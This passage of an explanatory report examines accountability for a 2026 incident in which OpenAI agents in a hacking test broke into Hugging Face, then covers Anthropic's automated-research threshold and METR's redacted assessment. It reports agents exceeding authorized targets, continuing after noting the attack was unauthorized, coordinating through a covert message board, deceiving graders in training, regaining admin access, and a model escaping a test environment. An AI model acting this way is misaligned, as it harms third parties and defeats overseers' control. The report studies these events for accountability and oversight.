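A few security experts preferred the simpler explanation that the model was just doing what it was asked. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two of them and disagrees. The transcripts support the post, because the instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and said that it would fail if it used any other.

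The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened if the managers had halted the tests on 27 June, though the models would still have had the same tendencies and might have shown them elsewhere. Using better-behaved models would also have prevented the attack, but the managers would have been just as unprepared for the next badly behaved one. Since either change could have prevented the harm, blaming the company is compatible with blaming the agents.

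### Whether the models' behaviour excuses anyone

Even if OpenAI's account of its models is true in every detail, it would excuse a person only if it showed that she could not have known what the agents might do, or could not have stopped them. Most of it suggests that people could have known or intervened. OpenAI discovered the cheating in training by reviewing the models' logged reasoning, where they openly described their attempts to deceive the graders. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, another LessWrong post, says the growing signs of trouble in training were not that hidden.

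It is fair to make some allowance for hindsight when judging the company. OpenAI's researchers already knew what to look for when they searched millions of runs. The company says its present monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the people who extended that system had already studied the incident, and the staff on duty in June did get an alert.

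There had also been more general warnings. Fortune (2026) reported that in April Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had broken out of an isolated test environment when told to try. In May, OpenAI said that one of its internal models had got round its restrictions to post results on a public website. Nobody had yet seen 700 agents attack a company together, but the test for foreseeability in negligence law is usually only whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. It was easy to foresee that agents in a hacking test with the safeguards off might hack something other than their intended target.

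An American judge, Learned Hand, put the test for negligence as an inequality in 1947. A precaution is worth taking if its burden is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss:

*B < P × L*

Some invented figures show how it might apply to 27 June. If stopping the run would have cost OpenAI $300,000 in delays, and a break-in at another company would have cost a total of $30 million, stopping was worthwhile at any chance of a break-in above 1%. Staff who had just watched agents improvise a message board and probe the network could hardly be confident that the chance was lower. But others would have borne most of the $30 million. If OpenAI's share was $3 million and the staff considered only that, they would have carried on unless the chance was above 10%.

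OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This reverses the default in June, when someone had to make the case for stopping.

Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorized. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". One agent declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because it considered this manipulative. A search of some 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

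If a person had written these things, they would be strong evidence that the person met the knowledge condition. Whether they show the same understanding in a model is part of the dispute about agency, but the answer makes little difference to whether OpenAI is answerable. If the agents understood what they were doing, OpenAI is in much the same position as an employer answering for its employees' actions. If they understood nothing, they were equipment, and OpenAI is still answerable because it built them and switched them on.

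Nguyen and colleagues are right that "the agents did it" is no defence, but they overstate the case in calling the agents' outputs "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". No person decided to launch the attack, even though people's decisions caused it. In *The great misalignment*, Gravestein makes a similar argument, pointing out that when a toaster catches fire, we call it a faulty product and don't say that it is misaligned with human values. But an engineer still has to find out why the toaster caught fire, and her findings don't excuse the manufacturer.

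### Many hands

The people at OpenAI who knew most about the message board do not seem to have had the power to decide what to do about it. This is a form of the problem of many hands, which the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described in his 1980 paper *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*.

Thompson objected that the person at the top may have known nothing, and that blaming everyone alike treats a junior clerk much like a minister. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion. By this test, an adviser is responsible for bad advice even if someone else makes the decision, and ignorance does not excuse an official who should have made sure her subordinates would keep her informed.

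| Who at OpenAI | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The team that noticed the activity around 26 May | An agent was using the board, and there was forbidden internet access | Raise the alarm |
| On-call staff, 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were using the board and probing the network | Advise stopping the run |
| Responders, 5–6 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the service | Ask for the tests to stay off until someone could explain the agents' behaviour |
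| Leaders of incident response | Apparently not about the board | Make sure that such reports reached them |
| Whoever approved the restart on 7 July | Not published | Wait |
| The people who designed the training and the test | The safeguards were off and the agents could work for days | Remove tasks that no model had ever solved, or watch the agents more closely |

The on-call staff are easy to blame because they had the clearest warning and gave the wrong advice, but they may have had no instructions for this situation. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. Its plan to "clarify decision rights" suggests that these were unclear in June. If an on-call engineer has to decide on a Saturday whether agents leaving each other notes is a security problem, a safety problem or just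 a curiosity, that engineer could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The leaders' ignorance is a weaker excuse. Their responders had known about the board since 27 June, and nine days later the leaders still had not grasped its existence or significance. By Thompson's standard, they are responsible for running an organisation in which such news did not reach them. The person who approved the restart is the hardest to judge. If she knew that agents had been coordinating, she took a serious risk with other people's computers. If nobody had told her, she approved the restart after an administrator-level compromise without finding out why it had happened. Or perhaps she did ask, and the responders believed they had fixed the problem.

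OpenAI's monitoring tool also played a part, but it worked on 27 June, so it would make no sense to blame it for what people did next. The agents presented an unusual version of the problem of many hands, because no single agent carried out the attack. One found the credentials, another found a way into Hugging Face's servers, and a third became a coordinator and assigned tasks to others. Agents with doubts sometimes posted them on the message board and treated agreement there as permission. Tracing which agent did what took the investigators several days and a great deal of computing.

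Thompson meant his theory for people, who can explain themselves and resign. A forum gains nothing by dividing blame among 700 copies of two models. Dividing it among the humans is worthwhile because there are perhaps only a few dozen of them, all with colleagues, emails and job descriptions, and a court could question every one.

### The lawsuit and the investigations

On 29 September the campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in the California Superior Court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. LASST argues that the incident forced it to divert work and resources. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking California's laws on data access and fraud, partly by switching off safeguards and setting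 the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

LASST's legal theory depends on two allegations. The first is that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this, either with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. The first should be easier to support with evidence, given what the agents wrote, if a court accepts that software can know anything. The second depends on what staff understood on 27 June and 7 July, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Wilful blindness generally means that a person suspected the truth and avoided confirming it, so carelessness would not be enough.

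A 2025 California law will help LASST because it prevents defendants in the state's courts from escaping liability by arguing that the AI was a "rogue agent" acting on its own. LASST still has to prove its case. It is asking for an injunction against unauthorised computer access and unfair business practices, not for compensation for Hugging Face. No court had considered these allegations when LASST filed the suit.

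Schneier asks why there have been no charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control through the early internet. Robert Morris, the graduate student who released it, was convicted. An appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. Morris had written his program to enter other people's computers. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to attack only the targets in the test, so a prosecutor would have trouble finding a human who intended the unauthorised access.

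This comes close to Danaher's retribution gap, though the gap may disappear once investigators have read the emails. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI is ultrahazardous. Let's treat it that way* would avoid the question of intention by treating advanced AI legally like blasting and other ultrahazardous activities. Liability would then be strict, as it was for the mill owner's reservoir, so Hugging Face could recover its losses, but this would not close the retribution gap.

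By early November, several public bodies were also looking into the incident. Nguyen and colleagues list a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (the federal consumer protection agency), a coalition of state attorneys general, and the individual attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. California's attorney general had served a subpoena. According to Lotz, Florida's had asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology.

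These bodies have powers that METR and Redwood Research lacked. METR's team saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them and could not impose penalties. Attorneys general can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and go to court. Their most useful question would be who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person had read beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues fear that investigators will ask about the AI agents instead. They also think it is revealing that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

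So far, OpenAI has imposed most of the known consequences on itself. It locked away the research model and stopped work on models derived from it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", in an exchange quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. OpenAI paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. These measures set back a company that is racing its competitors, but no forum imposed them, and OpenAI can decide when they end.

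### What would recur if the agents were building a model

The agents in ExploitGym were trying to pass a test, and the model they ran on did not change between 8 and 13 July. If they had been writing training data or experiment code for a successor, many of the same conditions would have applied. The work would have happened before release, when most product law does not apply. Thousands of agents would have worked in parallel for days on shared infrastructure and been rewarded for results that only an automatic scorer checked. Some of their tasks would have been impossible, as research tasks often are.

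Habits also passed from one group of agents to another without anyone intending it. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the July message board ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed, and training had reinforced the use of such channels in other cases. Wiping the earlier board on 6 July did not remove what the model had already learned. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. Wijk and colleagues also mention a later group that found the old board and began using its method of signing messages.

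People at a company that automates its research will also rely increasingly on AI to tell them what their other AI systems have been doing. Wijk and colleagues could not have covered the material in six days without GPT-5.6 Sol, and they used it even though they knew it might mislead them. An engineer who reviews a new model's training by reading the old model's summaries will be in much the same position, probably with less time and no outside help.

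An incident like this would also be harder to stop if the agents were helping to build their successors. OpenAI owned these agents and could end the incident by shutting down one family of models and those derived from it, but it still took nine days after the confirmation on 20 July to find the last one. If the research model had spent June preparing the next generation, OpenAI would also have had to work out which of that generation's data came from agents that were cheating at the time, and then decide whether to discard the new model.

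## Anthropic's acceleration threshold and its outside assessment

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI itself decided when to pause and resume its training. Anthropic had tried to settle such decisions in advance, in a voluntary policy that ties its safeguards to what its models can do. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The company had written the threshold, revised it in April and July, and itself decided that it had been met. The evaluator METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's pace of research, but Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could read.

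### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other, which caused the argument in November, is "dramatic acceleration". It has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The new pace must be double what the company would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it had kept up without such help over at least three generations of models.
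- Automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that the trend would probably bring still faster progress.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer triples its computing power in a normal year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain is 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' improvement in one. A company could therefore help its researchers a good deal without coming near the threshold.

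The July revision excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose good ideas are running out, and the pace of progress would have halved without AI but stays constant with it. Research is then going twice as fast as it would without AI, but this does not count because the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue, and it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That choice is defensible, but a company in this position would still depend heavily on its models, since it would lose half its progress without them.

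There is no sign that Anthropic changed the definition to avoid reaching the threshold, and it published a marked-up copy of the changes. But the new wording took effect a week before the date Anthropic used for assessing its models in its next risk report, and nobody outside the company had to agree to it. The board approves such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to appoint some of its directors.

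### The commitment to pause

Crossing a threshold used to have a fairly clear consequence. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. If it could not install them immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. In its history of the policy, Anthropic describes the 2024 version as maintaining a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

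The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests had been less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and the safeguards needed for more capable models might be beyond any one company. RAND, an American research organisation, had judged that nobody could yet protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against the most capable state attackers.

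The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, at the threshold for automated research the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. For example, it plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious conduct by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals public targets that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, but does not promise to meet it unilaterally. Under that standard, a developer should argue convincingly that neither state-backed thieves nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have not picked up dangerous goals in training.

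Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. If it has a model past the threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against one careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

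Anthropic's defence is that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. This may be right, depending on how much a leader's pause would slow the companies behind it, which nobody has measured. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

Anthropic also has a lot of money at stake. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus for the company's planned share sale and concluded that self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also found that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead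 rests largely on what competitors are doing.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, the report ran to 186 pages and still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because the models had become too capable for the company's best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the claim that mattered most for the threshold, that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

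Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

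Anthropic's public statement was true if the central estimate was right. But it assured readers that the company was below the threshold, and the estimate was too close to the threshold and too uncertain to support that assurance. Readers could not see the company's doubts. A regulator would have had little basis for acting against the statement, because California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI, forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable ones made in good faith.

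METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the acceleration threshold. METR had been more critical of the company's first risk report, from February. In May, METR (2026) found that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion, although METR accepted the conclusion on other grounds. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that research might speed up substantially well before AI could do all of it. METR expected the company to revise the public version in response.

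Anthropic's wording changed again in November, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the first week, it wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published safety documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in another amendment quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

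American securities law may help explain the candour. A company is generally liable to people who buy its shares for material misstatements in the registration statement, even if it was not careless. Nobody has a comparable claim over a risk report. The evidence had also changed since August, so the law may not be the whole explanation. Investors are a forum in Bovens's sense, and they have real power, but they mostly want to know whether the company will make money.

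The consequences of the determination are less clear. The policy requires outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions so serious that readers can't judge the conclusions for themselves. At least one reviewer must then receive an almost complete copy, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. But a model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. In November Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold but its newest model had not. Read literally, the policy allows Anthropic to meet its threshold without having any model that triggers the review. Anthropic may not intend that reading, and the Trust can request a review in any case. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still current, with this wording unchanged.

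### METR's eleven weeks

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with about two and a half people's worth of time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR runs on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. Anthropic did, however, give METR free use of its models. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, but it learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as those it sold.

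The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Main analysis of Anthropic's models |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same data under other analytical choices |
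| 1.4 times | Models from all developers included |
| About 2 times | Overall judgement of most of the team, including evidence the public can't see |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the main estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A year would bring about five extra weeks of progress at 1.1 and nearly two extra years at 2.9. In its overall judgement, METR said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

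METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling.

The team attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but with AI's help they now tried far more of them. AI was not yet independently making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff saw early signs that it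 might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's published assessment without METR's consent. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had done so, and to say whether its findings depended on the missing information. At the top of its report, METR disclosed that most of its best evidence was missing. A table lists the kinds of evidence METR could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

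Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also called the details commercially sensitive.

The reason for the redactions is serious, because a report that describes a technique for faster research could speed up every other laboratory, including careless ones. But the same reason applies to almost any good evidence about how fast a company is progressing and why, so the most important facts are also the easiest to justify removing. Outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction protected the public or the company's commercial interests. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and told readers that they had to rely on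 its judgement more than would be ideal. Because redactions can be disclosed, readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

Anthropic also cancelled METR's check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It cancelled this part of the assessment halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The split in computing power is one of the few facts outsiders could have used to judge whether the company's safety work was keeping up.

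METR disclosed a conflict of interest: one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had said something similar about their report on OpenAI. As at OpenAI, METR could not insist on an answer or impose a penalty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, since a subpoena would not require Anthropic's consent. Some of the 2026 proposals would make outside verification mandatory.

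### Whether Anthropic had already crossed the line

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. She thought the published version was enough to decide whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published on 6 November, she argued that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason, so Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected to happen next.

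Cotra also worked out how much AI must be helping each researcher. In the policy's example, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, and she allows a range of two to three. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, as well as time to have them. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight,

*rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)*

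With computing power fixed, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she estimates that doubling the rate now would take around ten times the labour. That is close to the result of informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work by a factor of 12 on average.

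Cotra's calculation assumes the doubling, which makes the match less impressive. If overall progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4, algorithms would need to improve 1.8 times as fast in the policy's example, and labour would need to rise only about threefold. The staff would then have overestimated their own speed-up by a factor of four, which is possible. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

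METR's central figures show a large effect, but there are other reasons to doubt that they meet the policy's strict wording. The policy compares the present with the fastest earlier stretch of progress, whereas METR's baseline may have been a slow period for Anthropic. If an earlier stretch had been a quarter faster than the baseline, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. The policy also requires progress to be double what it would be without AI. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have been 1.18, and 1.9 is only 1.6 times that. Finally, the index measures well-specified tasks, which may not represent the "aggregate capabilities" that the policy mentions.

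The data might also reflect a one-time jump instead of a lasting change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) describes having Claude redraw METR's graph and finding that it fitted quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A lasting change of pace would suggest that AI is feeding back into research, while a single jump need not lead to another. Mowshowitz concedes that the publicly released models alone could support a jump with no other change, but METR's data on unreleased models count against that. The decisive evidence on one of the main points in dispute therefore came from models that only Anthropic had, and outsiders saw it only because the company agreed.

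On balance, the evidence supports a fairly large acceleration, but it does not show that Anthropic had met its own definition before November. The definition, however, requires only that the company expect a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause. That standard suits a warning sign, which is of little use if people wait for certainty, but it leaves the timing largely to the company's judgement.

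### Assessing a moving company

At twice the earlier pace, METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic covered as much progress as 22 weeks would have before. At METR's lowest and highest figures, 1.3 and 3 times the earlier pace, they covered the equivalent of about 14 or 33 weeks. METR would have had to finish in five and a half weeks at the doubled pace for its findings to be as current as those of an eleven-week inquiry at the earlier pace.

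The full delay was longer. METR published its verdict on the August risk report 16 weeks after the date to which the report's assessment of Anthropic's models applied, enough time for as much progress as 32 weeks would have brought at the old pace. By then the company had newer models and was about to announce that it had met the threshold. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, but each of those intervals now covers as much progress as six to twelve months once did. Speed and delay combined in the same way to ruin Knight Capital, even though its staff knew within minutes that something was wrong.

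A larger team might have finished sooner, but Anthropic's researchers would still have needed time for interviews. Evaluators who stay inside the company would help more, because they would not have to relearn its systems for each assessment. Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators could achieve this if the company cannot withdraw their access midway. Evaluators can also work faster by using AI, but if they use the company's models, they depend partly on those models to judge the company. METR used the free tokens it received from Anthropic mostly to analyse data.

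### Who may talk to an evaluator

Assessments like this also depend on what employees feel free to say. On 9 October 2026, while METR was still at Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

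The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still pass on a secret without permission, and their employer may reasonably object. A company can also write its rules so broadly that any useful conversation with an evaluator breaks one of them. To choose between them, an outsider would need to know what information METR received, whether a written rule or an agreement with METR covered it, and whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from other employees. A court could find this out if the researchers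 sued. METR cannot simply settle the question by publishing what it learned, because that might expose the information OpenAI says it was protecting.

California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious AI risks if they report a substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. An employee who takes the same concern to METR depends mainly on the employer's permission, even if METR understands the technical problem much better than a prosecutor would.

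Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. The company promises not to retaliate and says non-disparagement clauses will not stop anyone from raising safety concerns. At least 200 employees must receive the complete risk report, so they can object if the public version is misleading. But these are the company's own rules, and an employee who suffered retaliation might struggle to enforce them.

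Whichever account of the OpenAI dismissals is right, other employees may decide to tell METR less. An ambiguous rule is enough to cause this, because interviewees have to guess mid-conversation which sentence could get them fired. METR's arrangement with Anthropic handled this better in one respect, because staff could explain what the internal numbers meant and the company removed what it considered secret before publication. The public still did not see most of the best evidence, but METR's researchers had heard it and could take it into account in their verdict.

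## Proposals to make AI systems themselves answerable in law

METR and the other investigators questioned companies and treated the AI systems as the companies' products. Some lawyers and politicians want the law to hold AI systems answerable too. The fact that software can't be imprisoned doesn't rule this out, since companies can't be imprisoned either and courts have long made them pay fines and damages.

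### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a new legal status for robots. It suggested in its resolution that, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Members feared that ordinary liability rules would fail once robots learned for themselves, an instance of the responsibility gap. The resolution was not binding, and electronic personality came last in its list of options, after compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

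A robot that is liable in its own right can compensate victims only with money that somebody has given it. If the owner of a delivery robot pays €20,000 into its fund and it causes €1 million of injuries, the victim is €980,000 short, while the owner can still buy another robot. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people would use electronic persons in this way to shield themselves from liability. In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in law, robotics and other fields signed an open letter against the proposal. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing legal status would suit a robot. A robot with the status of a human being would acquire human rights, and one with the status of a company would still need human beings to represent and direct it.

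The European Commission did not take up the idea of making AI systems legal persons. Its expert group concluded in 2019 that existing people and organisations could answer for the harm AI causes, and in October 2020 the European Parliament itself declared legal personality for AI unnecessary. The EU instead extended manufacturers' strict liability to software.

### Property for AI systems, or duties alone

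Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, revived the idea in the United States for a different purpose, which was to prevent violent conflict between humans and highly capable AI systems. They argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under present law the two sides would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would do best to disable the other, whatever the other did, even though the fight would do both great harm.

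Some invented scores show how legal rights might help by enabling trade. Suppose each side scores 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent scores 4 and leaves it with 0. Each side then does better to attack, whatever the other does. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 5, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack (1 instead of 0), so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

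Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the basic private-law rights that companies have, to make contracts, hold property and sue over injuries. Without these rights, a system couldn't trade for long, because anyone could take its earnings or ignore its contracts. A system that held property would also have something a court could take away. But a hostile system could spend that property on computing power. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, thinks granting robots rights "would be the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history". Public opinion seems closer to his view. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too?* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters wanted AI always treated as a tool, and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

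Other lawyers would impose duties on AI agents and leave the question of rights open. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose legally requiring AI agents in high-stakes work to refuse illegal orders. They worry most about governments, where legal immunities often protect officials. Today, a president who wants to read his opponents' email needs clerks and technicians, some of whom will refuse. He would have less trouble with "AI henchmen", the paper's term for agents that serve their principal whatever the law says.

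The law binds persons, so an AI agent that does something illegal for a human to do has itself broken no law. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) compares two ways to address this problem. A court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, or the legislature could impose legal duties on AI agents themselves. The first approach needs no new legal category, but it becomes strained when an agent copies itself, talks to hundreds of people at once and erases its own memory, since no human could do the same. It also fails for any law written only for AI.

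O'Keefe's preferred solution, real legal duties for AI agents, would also help with vicarious liability, which requires a wrong by the agent. Breaking such a duty would be that wrong, so the practical effect of the duty may be that the company that used the agent has to pay.

Whether agents would obey is less certain. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that a system trained by deep learning is not code in the usual sense, so nobody can write a prohibition into it and rely on the result. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, some agents carried on after noting that it was unauthorised. O'Keefe and his co-authors want developers to train obedience to law as a basic motive, but this may not work, since OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers against its wishes.

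### Agents that belong to nobody

These duties assume that the agent acts for someone. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses a founder who uses AI agents instead of staff and then leaves them unsupervised. Whether a court could hold that founder vicariously liable is, according to the paper, an open problem, but there is at least a founder to sue.

P. A. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, is concerned with agents that have no one behind them. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Nine days later, in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) pointed out that the state could sue because it knew whose agents were involved. Lopez imagines Lucy, an agent that somebody started in a laboratory or on a teenager's laptop. Lucy opens a cryptocurrency wallet that only it controls, copies itself to a rented server and keeps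 pursuing a goal of its own. Lopez concedes that nobody has documented such a system, but sees no technical barrier to one.

Lopez proposes a kind of credit system for AI. The AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* describes keeping a record of each system's reputation and holding the systems themselves liable. People who supplied computing power to a malicious system could also be liable for the damage it did. Lopez's *AI Legal Personhood* calls the new legal status for AI systems "Digital Entity".

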